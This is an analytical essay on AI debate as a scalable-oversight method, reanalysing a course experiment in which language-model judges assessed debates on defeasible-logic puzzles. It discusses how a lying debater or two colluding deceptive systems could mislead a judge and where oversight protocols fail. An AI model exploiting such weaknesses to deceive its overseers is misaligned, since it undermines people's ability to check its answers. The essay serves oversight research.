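The protocol also needs the argument to be stable, meaning that if every subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. Bob can then respond to a true argument as he did to the obfuscated one, by saying that one of the ten subclaims is probably false, and his estimate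 for each subclaim will still be close to correct.

If an argument is not stable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. Alice still cannot gain by lying, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful, not to be safe. They doubt that mathematical proofs are stable and suggest checking those by machine instead. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

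Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors, or pick a subclaim at random, with weights computed from the argument's structure. In the two-thirds example, he picks a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. Over d levels, his chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of debates needed grows as ρᵈ. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only put questions to the judge and uses no information about how the judge decides.

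Defeasible puzzles score poorly on this measure. In the simplified depth-2 case, the answer depends on four facts, and losing any one of them overturns it. Each conflict usually adds another critical point, which is the preference between the two rules if both rules' conditions hold, or the missing condition if the preferred rule fails. As a result, there are about 4.6 critical points at low conflict and 6.4 at high conflict. More conflict therefore makes an argument less stable and random checks less likely to find its one flaw, but it doesn't hinder a debater who can see the flaw directly.

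The low query counts for debate also depend on one debater arguing for the truth. An experimenter can guarantee this by assigning the right answer to one side, but two debaters who choose freely may both be wrong. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption by questioning a single model and resetting it between questions, so that it cannot fit its answers to one another. In their test, the judge needed a median of about 76 queries on computations that would otherwise take up to 67 million. Their method requires a result that stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it depends on change. The museum puzzle doesn't meet this requirement, because removing the court's ban reverses the answer.

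### What each case predicts

A rough calculation shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a judge working alone must get every critical point right and has a 95 percent chance on each. It would score 79 percent at low conflict and 72 percent at high conflict. After a debate it has to check only one critical point, with the same reliability, but each rival rule gives a debater some chance of misleading it. The reliability and the chances of being misled are invented, while the numbers of critical points and rival rules come from the simplified puzzles.

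| Chance that a rival rule misleads the judge | Accuracy after debate, low / high conflict | Δ at low conflict | Δ at high conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% / 95% | +16 points | +23 points |
| 10% | 89% / 74% | +10 points | +2 points |
| 20% | 83% / 56% | +4 points | −16 points |

Δ grows with conflict when the chance is below about 4 percent and shrinks when it is above that. Real judges won't follow such a simple formula, but the example suggests that even a fairly small tendency to accept misapplied rules could cancel the benefit of less searching.

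If the argument that conflict makes debate more useful is right, debate should correct a larger share of the judge's wrong answers as conflict rises, while the share of right answers it makes wrong should stay about the same. Gains should also be larger on deeper puzzles. If the argument that conflict makes debate less useful is right, debate should make a larger share of right answers wrong as conflict rises, especially on problems where a preferred rule does not apply or where the answer is "unknown". A judge alone also has the most searching to do on these problems, so the two predictions differ most there. Both effects can occur at once and leave Δ unchanged, so an experiment needs to count separately the answers that debate corrects and those it makes wrong.

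## The experiment that varied the level of conflict

*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning*, the course project that supplied the crow and liger puzzles, is the only experiment known to have measured how debate affects a judge's accuracy at more than one level of conflict. Ilma Aliya Fiddien, an AI engineer in Jakarta, did the work alone in four weeks for BlueDot Impact's course on AI alignment. She published it as a blog post in early 2025, without peer review, and expanded it that October after feedback from the course's judges. All the models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. In her résumé, Fiddien (2025) reports that judges of moderate capability could evaluate sophisticated debates, "sometimes better than higher-capability LLMs".

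### How the experiment worked

Fiddien took 120 problems from BoardgameQA, 60 from the low-conflict dataset and 60 from the high-conflict one. She left out the medium level to make the contrast as large as possible. The right answers were split evenly among "proved", "disproved" and "unknown".

Two copies of the same model then debated each problem for three rounds, with a program checking their quotations. In one set of debates both copies were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model at the time, and in the other both were the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One debater always had the right answer, and the other had the fixed wrong answer that Fiddien had paired with it. (In an earlier trial neither debater had the right answer, so the judges scored zero.)

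Fiddien used five models as judges and sorted them into two tiers by their scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The moderate tier included Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the high tier included Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. She did not have time to test reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1.

Each judge first answered the problems directly, choosing among all three answers. After a debate, it chose only between the two answers the debaters had defended, so the comparison favors debate. Every debate ran twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time, so each judge gave 240 verdicts on each set, except that DeepSeek V3 gave only 81 on the Sonnet debates because its server was too slow.

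### Ten combinations of debaters and judge

The table gives Fiddien's accuracy figures and two columns derived from her significance tests. She used McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where a judge went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The statistic she reports for each judge is the smaller of those two counts, and the larger can be worked out from the change in the total number of right answers. For Haiku judging Sonnet debates, the statistic is 28 and the number of right answers rose from 110 to 162, so debate spoiled 28 right answers and corrected 80 wrong ones. Her p-values fit this reading for all ten combinations.

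| Debaters | Judge | Direct answer | After debate | Δ (points) | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.8% | 67.5% | +21.7 | 80 | 28 |
| Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 (81 verdicts) | 64.2% | 79.0% | +14.8 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 65.8% | +5.8 | 64 | 50 |
| Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 61.3% | −7.9 | 34 | 53 |
| Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.8% | 50.8% | −10.0 | 42 | 66 |
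| Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.8% | 59.2% | +13.3 | 66 | 34 |
| Haiku | DeepSeek V3 | 57.5% | 63.7% | +6.2 | 62 | 47 |
| Haiku | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 65.4% | +5.4 | 64 | 51 |
| Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 55.8% | −13.3 | 32 | 64 |
| Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.8% | 47.1% | −13.7 | 39 | 72 |

Six of the ten differences are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Haiku gained significantly on both sets of debates, and Gemini lost significantly on both. The other two significant differences are DeepSeek's gain on the Sonnet debates and Sonnet's loss on the Haiku debates. Sonnet's loss on its own debates is just short of significant (p = 0.053). *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* gives a p-value of 0.0014 for that loss in one passage, but its table of tests shows that this value is for Sonnet's loss on the Haiku debates.

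The small differences are the net result of many changes in both directions. GPT-4o gained only 14 right answers overall from the Sonnet debates, but 114 of its 240 verdicts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Gemini, judging the same debates, corrected 45 percent of its wrong answers and got 45 percent of its previously right ones wrong, which is about what would happen if it chose between the two debaters at random.

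All four judges that read both full sets of debates were more accurate when the better debater, Sonnet, argued. Haiku's accuracy rose by 8 points, Sonnet's by 5, Gemini's by 4 and GPT-4o's by less than 1. A judge's direct answers do not depend on who debates, so these gains come from the debates. They are the project's cleanest evidence on the capability gap, though the gap here is only between two models from the same family.

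Comparing the judges is harder because their baselines were so different. Haiku corrected 62 percent of its wrong answers after the Sonnet debates and changed 25 percent of its right ones to wrong. For Sonnet, the rates were 46 percent and 32 percent. Haiku did better on both counts, but even with Haiku's rates, Sonnet's Δ would have been only about +1 point, because Sonnet started with 166 right answers and 74 wrong ones. About 20 of the 30 points between Haiku's Δ and Sonnet's therefore come from the difference in baselines.

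The same effect could explain why the tiers predict so little. Gemini belongs to the moderate tier, but its direct answers were slightly better than those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. On the Haiku debates, the three judges with the lowest baselines all gained, and the two with the highest both lost about 13 points. A judge's baseline on these puzzles is a better guide than its tier to whether debate helped it.

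### Low conflict against high conflict

Fiddien writes that debate changed most judges' accuracy by less than 10 points on low-conflict problems and had larger effects on high-conflict ones. She gives high-conflict figures for two judges of the Sonnet debates. Haiku's accuracy rose by 28.3 points and Sonnet's fell by 6.7. Each judge gave half its verdicts at each level, so its overall Δ is the average of its Δs at the two levels, and its low-conflict Δ can be calculated from the overall and high-conflict figures.

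| Judge of the Sonnet debates | Δ at low conflict | Δ at high conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +15.0 points | +28.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −9.2 points | −6.7 points | +2.5 points |

Relative to its own baseline, each judge did better at high conflict than on the easier problems. Haiku gained at high conflict, while Sonnet lost 6.7 points, slightly less than it lost on the easier problems. Fiddien calls Sonnet's loss unexpected and contrasts it with Haiku's gain, but the contrast doesn't show that conflict makes a strong judge fail.

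The difference between the levels is negligible for Sonnet, at three verdicts out of 240, and 16 verdicts for Haiku. Each problem appears twice, so the 240 verdicts are probably not all independent. Even if they were, a 95 percent interval for Haiku's difference would run from about −3 to +29 points. The data weakly suggest that debate is more useful at high conflict, but they do not rule out that conflict made no difference.

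A larger Δ at high conflict also may not mean that Haiku made better use of those debates. Kazemi and colleagues found that models answering directly do worse as conflict rises, so Haiku's baseline may have been lower at high conflict. If the debates corrected the same share of its wrong answers and spoiled the same share of its right answers at both levels as they did overall, each point lower its baseline was would add about 0.9 points to Δ. A baseline 15 points lower at high conflict than at low conflict would then produce the whole difference. Checking this would require separate baselines for the two levels, but Fiddien reports only the combined ones.

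### Which answers debate changed

The results also depend on the correct answer. On the 80 problems where it was "disproved", the Haiku debates gained Haiku 38 correct verdicts, or 47.5 percentage points. Its total gain from those debates was 32 verdicts, so it lost six across the other two kinds of problem. Fiddien suggests that arguing against "unknown" may help a judge recognise claims that are definitely false. A simpler possibility is that nobody defended "proved" in these debates, so the judge could no longer choose it by mistake.

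When the right answer was "proved", the high-tier judges kept what she calls reasonable accuracy, while Gemini's accuracy fell by 32.5 percentage points. That is 26 fewer correct verdicts, enough to account for all of Gemini's overall loss on one set of debates or most of its loss on the other.

Most judges improved on the "unknown" problems, and DeepSeek V3 gained 28.6 points on those in the Sonnet debates, though that figure is based on a few dozen verdicts at most. If having no rule to quote put the "unknown" side at a disadvantage, one would expect judges to do worse on these problems. Here too the debate had already removed one wrong answer, so a judge that had wrongly answered "disproved" on its own could not do so again, and had an even chance of being right if it guessed.

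### Three explanations for Sonnet's errors

In the October revision, Fiddien looks at 37 verdicts on the Sonnet debates in which Sonnet was wrong and Haiku was right. She describes three patterns in Sonnet's reasoning.

"Abstraction escalation" accounts for 18 cases. Sonnet analyses which rules outrank others and neglects to check whether the rules apply. Suppose one rule establishes X, another establishes Y, and the second has priority over some third rule. Haiku checks the conditions and combines X with Y, while Sonnet analyses how the priority affects the result, even when it concerns a separate chain of reasoning and has no effect.

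In 14 cases of "uncertainty compounding", Sonnet adds doubt with each inference. It treats a fact derived from one rule and then used in another as less certain than a fact stated in the problem, so it answers "unknown" even though the rules give a definite answer. Haiku accepts a rule's conclusion when the rule's conditions hold.

Fiddien classifies 11 cases as "verification paralysis". The judge can see which quotations the program has verified. In these cases, Sonnet rejects a sound argument because the debater did not quote every step, even when the missing step follows from verified ones. Haiku is more likely to accept an argument that seems coherent.

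The three counts add up to 43, so some verdicts fit more than one pattern. Fiddien does not explain how she sorted the verdicts, and no second reader checked the labels. In an earlier part of the post, which remains after the revision, she says a systematic analysis of these cases was beyond the scope of the four-week project.

Her sample contains only problems that Haiku got right. Haiku gave 15 more correct verdicts than Sonnet on these debates, so if Haiku alone was right in 37 cases, Sonnet alone must have been right in 22. Nobody has examined the reasoning in those 22 cases, where Haiku may have ignored preferences that mattered or accepted arguments with real gaps. Haiku's directness, which looks healthy in her sample, could be carelessness in those cases.

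The evidence that Sonnet resorts to "unknown" when uncertain is weaker than it looks. Fiddien points to the 22 of the 37 problems whose right answer was "disproved", but the only other option in those debates was "unknown", so any judge that got the problem wrong had to choose it. Kazemi and colleagues (2025) also found overuse of "unknown" without a debate in most of the models they checked for it, so the overuse does not need an explanation specific to debate or to strong judges.

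Preferences can't explain all of the errors either. Of the 37 cases, 19 come from low-conflict problems, many of which contain no conflict for a preference to resolve. The split is less even in the Haiku debates, where 23 of the 39 verdicts on which Haiku was right and Sonnet wrong concern high-conflict problems.

Fiddien offers four hypotheses about why a more capable model would reason this way. Training on human ratings may reward nuanced, hedged answers. Strong models may write and expect elaborate arguments, which work badly in short debates with checked quotations. They may be built for broad knowledge, while these puzzles need a narrow chain of inferences. Or they may represent uncertainty in more detail, so a word like "never" makes them look for exceptions.

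A habit of hedging or a weakness at narrow logic should also have hurt Sonnet's direct answers, but Sonnet was the best of the five when working alone. Something about reading a debate must therefore be part of the cause, so the most promising hypothesis is the one about elaborate arguments and checked quotations. An experimenter could test it easily by giving the same transcripts to the same judges with the verification labels removed.

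### Two verdicts on the liger problem

*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* reproduces both judges' reasoning on the liger problem, where the right answer is "proved". Rule 6 implies that the liger suspects the goat. Rule 3 has priority over rule 6 but does not apply, because nothing establishes that the songbird does not hug the liger. Debater A argued for "disproved" and debater B for "proved".

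Haiku sided with B. It listed rule 3, rule 6 and the facts about the beetle as verified, but could not trust the quotation about rule 5 that A relied on, because it was unverified. Rule 5 can stop the pelican from swearing to the liger. Haiku wrote that the beetle's actions "might indicate wanting to see the bear", so rule 6 seemed to lead more directly to an answer. It concluded that the evidence "leans towards" the liger suspecting the goat.

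The verdict is right, but Haiku's reasoning does not support it. Haiku copied out rule 3, including the condition about the songbird, but never checked whether that condition held. It also did not mention rule 1, which directly establishes that an animal that has done what the beetle did wants to see the bear. Haiku got the effect of rule 5 backwards. If rule 5 does not apply, the pelican does swear to the liger, which satisfies one of rule 3's two conditions and strengthens the case for "disproved". Haiku had listed rule 5 among the strengths of A's argument, although that argument required the pelican to swear.

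Sonnet chose A because rule 3 has priority over rule 6 and contains the word "never". It wrote that the conditions for rule 3 "appear to be met based on verified quotes". It treated the link between the beetle and the bear as unverified because nobody had quoted rule 1, and it also identified rule 5's condition about the dalmatian as unverified.

None of the quotations Sonnet listed shows that the songbird does not hug the liger. One of them, that rule 5 prevents the pelican from swearing, would defeat rule 3 if true. Sonnet treated "has priority" as meaning "wins", which Fiddien calls "preference hierarchy paralysis". But Sonnet does not seem paralysed. It reached a definite answer and treated "never" as strengthening rule 3, whereas Fiddien's fourth hypothesis is that the word prompts a search for exceptions.

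Sonnet's written reasoning also does not suggest that it was counting unmentioned things as false, since it never discusses the songbird. Sonnet's answer would be right under that everyday reading.

Neither judge's list of verified quotations is reliable. Both include a version of rule 6 that differs from the printed problem, and Sonnet's line about rule 5 does not appear there either. A program that looks for exact matches should have rejected both lines, so the judges may have been paraphrasing or treating unverified text as verified. Elasky and colleagues later addressed this kind of problem in debates about grid puzzles by instructing judges to treat the original puzzle as the primary evidence and the debaters' speeches as optional, and to ignore the debaters' confidence and rhetoric. Sonnet needed an instruction like that, because it discounted rule 1 on the grounds that no debater had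 quoted it, even though Sonnet itself referred to the rule by number.

### The case for weaker judges

Fiddien concludes that a moderately capable model can judge a debate between stronger models better than one of those stronger models can. Her best evidence is a direct comparison of Haiku and Sonnet as judges, which does not depend on the baselines. Both read the same debates and chose between the same two answers. Haiku was right in 67.5 percent of its verdicts and Sonnet in 61.3 percent. Haiku also did better on the debates between two Haikus, by 59.2 percent to 55.8, even though it scored 23 points below Sonnet when each worked on the puzzles alone.

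If that holds more widely, it is good news for the original purpose of debate, because a simple reasoner might check a short argument more reliably than a sophisticated one that keeps finding complications. Fiddien even suggests that the limits of human reasoning could be an advantage in supervising AI. She proposes training specialised judge models to evaluate logic decisively, and separating arguments about the facts of a case from arguments about which rule takes precedence. She also proposes using three debaters, one for each possible answer, so that one of them always defends the correct answer.

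The evidence for the general claim is thin, so the "sometimes" in Fiddien's résumé is about right. On the Sonnet debates, Haiku was right and Sonnet wrong in 37 cases, and the reverse was true in 22. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for that difference, again treating every verdict as independent. Other judges don't follow the pattern. On the Haiku debates, the two most accurate judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, both from the high tier, and the least accurate was Gemini, from the moderate tier. On the Sonnet debates, Haiku beat GPT-4o by only four verdicts in 240. The narrower finding is that Sonnet judged poorly for a model so good at the puzzles, while Haiku judged surprisingly well for a model so bad at them.

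Later work suggests that debate is less useful to weak judges than to strong ones. Carro and colleagues concluded in 2026 that weaker models do not correct their judgments through debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the weakest judge did 6.3 percent better on average with the collaborative procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. The proposed explanation is that only a strong judge can draw useful information from a clash between two complex arguments. The experiment did not compare debate with the judge's direct answers, so a weak judge could still gain from debate, as Haiku did, but gain more from the collaborative procedure.

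## What the experiment's comparison can and cannot show

Fiddien's judges chose from three answers when they worked alone, but from only two after a debate. *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* presents the three-way baseline as an advance on earlier two-way tests because it allows a finer analysis of the reasoning. However, part of Δ comes from judges having one fewer wrong answer to choose from after a debate. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by reducing each multiple-choice question to the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so their judges chose between the same two answers with and without a debate.

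### The gain from losing an option

A judge that ignores the debate can still score higher after it, because the debate leaves out one of the two wrong answers. Suppose the judge keeps its own answer when that answer is still available and guesses between the remaining two when it isn't. Working alone, Haiku got 110 of 240 right and 130 wrong. If its errors were split evenly between the two wrong answers, 65 of them were on the one the debate leaves out. Guessing would get about half of those right, raising its score to 142.5 out of 240, or 59.4 percent. Its actual score after the Haiku debates was 142.

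In general, a judge with direct accuracy b would rise to

b + (1 − b)/4

A standard formula used in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) leads to the same correction. It rescales accuracy so that 0 is the accuracy expected from guessing and 1 is a perfect score, whatever the number of options. On that scale, a three-option score of b equals a two-option score of b + (1 − b)/4.

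Fiddien did not make this correction, but the table applies it to her published figures. The last column shows the share of the judge's own errors that would have to be on the missing answer for its absence to explain the whole gain. The even-spread assumption is that 50 percent of those errors are on the missing answer.

| Debaters | Judge | Adjusted baseline | After debate | Difference (points) | Share of errors that would explain the gain |
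|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.4% | 67.5% | +8.1 | 80% |
| Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 (81 verdicts) | 73.1% | 79.0% | +5.9 | 83% |
| Sonnet | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 65.8% | −4.2 | 29% |
| Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 61.3% | −15.6 | no gain |
| Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.6% | 50.8% | −19.8 | no gain |
| Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.4% | 59.2% | −0.2 | 49% |
| Haiku | DeepSeek V3 | 68.1% | 63.7% | −4.4 | 29% |
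| Haiku | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 65.4% | −4.6 | 27% |
| Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 55.8% | −21.0 | no gain |
| Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.6% | 47.1% | −23.5 | no gain |

Six of the ten combinations showed a gain before the correction, but only two still do afterwards, those in which Haiku and DeepSeek V3 judge Sonnet debates. Even in these two, the missing option accounts for more than half of the original gain.

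These results depend on how the judges' errors were distributed, which Fiddien does not report. If the judges never wrongly chose the missing answer, the original baselines would be the right ones. If all their errors were of this kind, guessing would correct half of them, and none of the ten combinations would show a benefit from the arguments. Assuming that half were of this kind is a reasonable middle case because of how she paired the answers. Many models choose "unknown" too often on these puzzles. That option is missing when the right answer is "proved" but available when it is "disproved", so a judge that makes this mistake equally often on both kinds of problem has half its errors on the missing answer. The same holds for a judge that overuses "proved" or "disproved".

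The assumption about guessing could be too pessimistic, since a judge's second choice may be better than a coin flip. Suppose that on every problem the judge picks the right answer with probability b and each of the two wrong ones with probability (1 − b)/2. If one wrong answer is removed and the judge's relative preference between the remaining two stays the same, its accuracy becomes 2b/(1 + b). This adjusted baseline is 62.9 percent for Haiku and 78.2 percent for DeepSeek. On the Sonnet debates, Haiku scores 4.6 points above its adjusted baseline and DeepSeek scores less than one point above its own.

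Tests of real models give mixed evidence on how much the number of options matters. In *SinhalaMMLU* (2025), which includes Sri Lankan school-leaving exams, randomly removing one wrong answer out of five improved every model tested. But *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) cites earlier work in which accuracy did not differ significantly among two, three and four options. When Lee and Son increased the number of options from 4 to 100, accuracy fell far more than chance would produce. One model's accuracy at spotting a Korean spelling error fell from 81 percent to 14 percent. A formula therefore cannot replace testing the judges directly with two options.

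### How the missing option affects the conflict comparison

Removing an option raises a judge's accuracy more when its baseline accuracy is lower. Suppose a judge working alone scores 60 percent at low conflict and 45 percent at high conflict. By the formula, removing an option adds 10 points at low conflict and 13.75 at high conflict. Debate would therefore appear 3.75 points more useful at high conflict even if the judge never read the debate.

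This effect is too small to explain Haiku's results by itself. Haiku's Δ on the Sonnet debates was 13.3 points larger at high conflict than at low. For the missing option alone to produce that difference, Haiku's direct accuracy would have to be 53 points lower at high conflict, at about 19 percent, which is well below chance. If the baselines differed by a more plausible 15 points, Haiku would still have a corrected gain of about 3 points at low conflict and 13 at high conflict. Sonnet would have corrected losses of about 15 and 16 points, so the slight advantage it seemed to have at high conflict would disappear.

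Leaving out the option "unknown" also has an effect in the opposite direction, because it can let a model find the answer without any reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues noticed this when they made a version of BoardgameQA without that option, and they had to put a conflict at the final step of every problem to prevent it.

In the crow puzzle, for example, the only rule about the photo leads to the conclusion that the crow acquires it, and nothing could establish the opposite. With three options, the judge must still check whether the rule applies, since the answer could be "unknown". If the only options are "proved" and "disproved", the judge can choose "proved" without checking. Fiddien offered this pair whenever the right answer was "proved". Based on the generator's probabilities, the final step has no rival rule in about 80 percent of low-conflict problems and 20 percent of high-conflict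 ones. The shortcut is therefore available more often at low conflict, where it would make debate look more useful.

It is doubtful whether judges took the shortcut, because Gemini's accuracy fell by 32.5 points on "proved" problems, where the shortcut would have helped it most. But the two effects have opposite signs, and we cannot tell which was larger without separate two-option baselines at each level.

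### The pair of options reveals the answer

Under Fiddien's fixed pairing, the two options offered to the judge reveal the correct answer. When the options are "proved" and "disproved", the answer is always "proved". When they are "disproved" and "unknown", it is always "disproved", and when they are "unknown" and "proved", it is always "unknown". Anyone who knew the pattern could score 100 percent without reading the problem or the debate.

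The judges had no obvious way to learn the pattern, but they could benefit from it by accident. A judge that ignored the arguments and always preferred "proved" to "disproved" and "disproved" to "unknown" would be right on every "proved" and "disproved" problem and wrong on every "unknown" one. It would score 66.7 percent, close to the 67.5 percent Haiku scored on the Sonnet debates. A judge with the opposite order of preference would score 33.3 percent. Of the six possible orders, three give each score. Swapping the debaters' positions does not remove this effect, because the judge prefers the same answer wherever it appears.

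The pattern of Haiku's advantage over Sonnet fits such a preference. Of the 37 Sonnet debates in which Haiku was right and Sonnet wrong, the right answer was "disproved" in 22, "proved" in 14 and "unknown" in only 1. On the Haiku debates, the numbers were 28, 10 and 1. Haiku may have followed the proofs better, but a judge that leaned towards "proved" and away from "unknown" would also beat Sonnet on those problems and lose to it on the "unknown" ones. If most of the 22 verdicts in which Sonnet was right and Haiku wrong concern "unknown" problems, the case for Haiku as the better judge becomes much weaker.

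Choosing the wrong answer in each pair at random would solve this. Each right answer would then appear equally often with each of the two wrong ones, and a judge with any fixed order of preference would score 50 percent.

### A score of zero

In an early trial, Fiddien assigned both debaters wrong answers, and every judge scored 0 percent. She calls this a catastrophic failure and suggests that deceptive systems could exploit it by agreeing on a persuasive falsehood. But the result follows from the rules of the trial, because a judge that must pick one of two wrong answers scores zero regardless of the arguments.

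The trial confirms that the judges had only two options. These models got between 46 and 69 percent right on their own, so at least one would almost certainly have chosen the third answer at some point if it had been available. To learn whether two dishonest debaters can mislead a judge, an experimenter would have to let the judge reject both, as some later experiments on mistaken debaters and critics do.

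### What the judge could see

Fiddien does not include the judges' prompts or say whether the judges saw the whole problem along with the transcript. The default prompts in the *AI Debate Simulator* include an instruction for the models to "think internally", but users can edit these prompts, and she does not say whether the experiment used the defaults.

The liger verdicts suggest that the judges were given only what the debaters had written. Neither judge used rule 1, which no debater had quoted. Both also worked from a list of verified quotations, as the judges in Khan and colleagues' study did when they could not read the story. Sonnet's verdict reflected rule 5's condition about the dalmatian, which is some evidence against this, but that information could have come from a debater's unverified remark.

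If the judges did not see the problem, the direct answers came from models with all the rules and the verdicts from models with only some of them. That would make debate look worse than it is, especially for a judge that could have solved the puzzle from the full text. It would also explain Sonnet's losses without a special theory about sophisticated reasoning, since its "verification paralysis" would be sensible caution in a judge that could not check unquoted steps. Publishing the judge's prompt would show whether the judges saw the problem.

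### 240 verdicts from 120 problems

For the judges with complete results, the significance tests use 240 cases. The judges' direct answers were right in 110, 138, 144, 146 and 166 of those cases. All five numbers are even, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 32. Probably each judge answered the 120 problems once, and Fiddien counted each direct answer twice to pair it with the two verdicts on that problem.

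McNemar's test treats all 240 cases as independent, so it overstates the evidence. In the worst case, the two verdicts on a problem always agree, and the experiment has half as much information as the test assumes. Halving the counts gives rough p-values for that case. Haiku's two gains remain significant, with p-values of about 0.03 on the Haiku debates and below 0.001 on the Sonnet debates. The losses of Sonnet and Gemini on the Haiku debates also remain significant, at about 0.03 and 0.04. The p-value rises to about 0.13 for Gemini's loss on the Sonnet debates and to about 0.17 for DeepSeek's gain. The true values lie between these and the published ones. Fiddien also ran ten tests without correcting for the extra chance of a false positive that each one adds.

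The evidence for DeepSeek's gain is also weak because its 81 verdicts could come from as few as 41 problems. They were not a typical selection either, since DeepSeek by itself got 64.2 percent of them right, compared with 57.5 percent over the full set. Its results on the two sets of debates are therefore not directly comparable.

Statisticians routinely correct for repeated measurements of the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for computing standard errors with related cases grouped into clusters, and for comparing two sets of answers question by question. According to Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, clustered standard errors on popular tests can be more than three times as large as naive ones. Here, with only two verdicts per problem, they can be at most about 1.4 times as large.

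These tests also compare Δ with zero, which is the wrong baseline when one option has disappeared. Against the adjusted baseline, and with a sample size of 120 problems, Haiku's gain of 8.1 points on the Sonnet debates has a 95 percent interval from about −2 to +18. DeepSeek's gain of 5.9 points has an interval from −4 to +16, even if all 81 verdicts are independent. Neither gain is clearly distinguishable from zero. Sonnet's shortfall of 15.6 points on its own debates is clearly distinguishable from zero, with an interval from about −25 to −6, and Gemini's shortfalls are larger. These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items because it estimates uncertainty poorly.

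The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that its debates harmed two of the judges than that they helped any judge, and even the evidence of harm depends on the judges having seen the rules.

### The claim about capability

Fiddien concludes that moderately capable judges benefit more from debate than highly capable ones. She bases this partly on models that judged debates between copies of themselves, where Haiku improved and Sonnet got worse. However, the p-value she cites for Sonnet, 0.0014, comes from the Haiku debates. Correcting for the missing option eliminates Haiku's improvement and roughly doubles Sonnet's loss.

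The comparison also has only one model on each side. Gemini, which is in the moderate tier with Haiku, scored about 20 points below its adjusted baseline on one set of debates and 24 below on the other. DeepSeek, which is in the high tier, is one of the two judges with any corrected gain. On the Sonnet debates, the corrected results average −5.8 points for the moderate tier and −4.6 for the high tier. On the Haiku debates, they average −11.9 and −10.0. The moderate tier does slightly worse both times, but the gap between Haiku and Gemini is more than ten times the gap between the tiers.

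The correction does not affect Haiku's lead over Sonnet on the same debates, but part of that lead may have come from Haiku's tendency to pick certain answers over others.

### A better test

The most important change is to have the judge choose between the same two answers before each debate, without seeing any arguments. This controls for both the smaller number of options and any shortcuts, because the judge can exploit them equally with and without the debate. The experimenter would choose the wrong answer at random and show the judge the full problem each time. The prompt would explain that a rule applies only if all its conditions have a proof.

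Kazemi and colleagues' two-answer version of the puzzles would be a poor substitute. Every problem in it has a conflict at the final step, so it has no conflict-free level. It also leaves out the answer "unknown", which requires the most searching from a judge working alone.

A better test would use all four conflict levels and make the problems equally long. Irrelevant facts and rules could pad the low-conflict problems, but Kazemi and colleagues found that adding many of them substantially lowered the accuracy of their trained models. An experimenter could instead build problems in pairs. In the museum puzzle, changing the conclusion of rule 2 from "the museum does not open" to "the café does not open" removes the conflict about the museum without changing the length, the facts or the answer. Any difference in Δ between the two versions would then come from the conflict. This works for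 problems with the answer "proved" or "disproved", but for "unknown" problems a solver would have to confirm that the answer stays the same.

The quantity to estimate is the interaction between debate and conflict:

(D − B at high conflict) − (D − B at low conflict)

The analysis should treat each problem, with all its debates and direct answers, as one unit. If the problems come in pairs, each pair should be one unit instead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases of them. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes routines for data paired by question and clustered by repeated sampling.

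Fiddien's data suggest how many problems this would take. In the complete sets of Sonnet debates, 36 to 48 percent of a judge's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.65 per problem. The table shows how many separate problems an experiment would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given interaction at the usual 5 percent significance level.

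| True difference in Δ between two levels | Problems needed at each level |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 170 |
| 13.3 points (Haiku's observed difference) | about 370 |
| 10 points | about 660 |
| 5 points | about 2,650 |

Fiddien had 60 problems at each level. By the same calculation, she could reliably detect only differences of at least about 33 points, or about 23 if the two verdicts on each problem were fully independent. Her failure to find a clear effect is therefore weak evidence that conflict has no effect.

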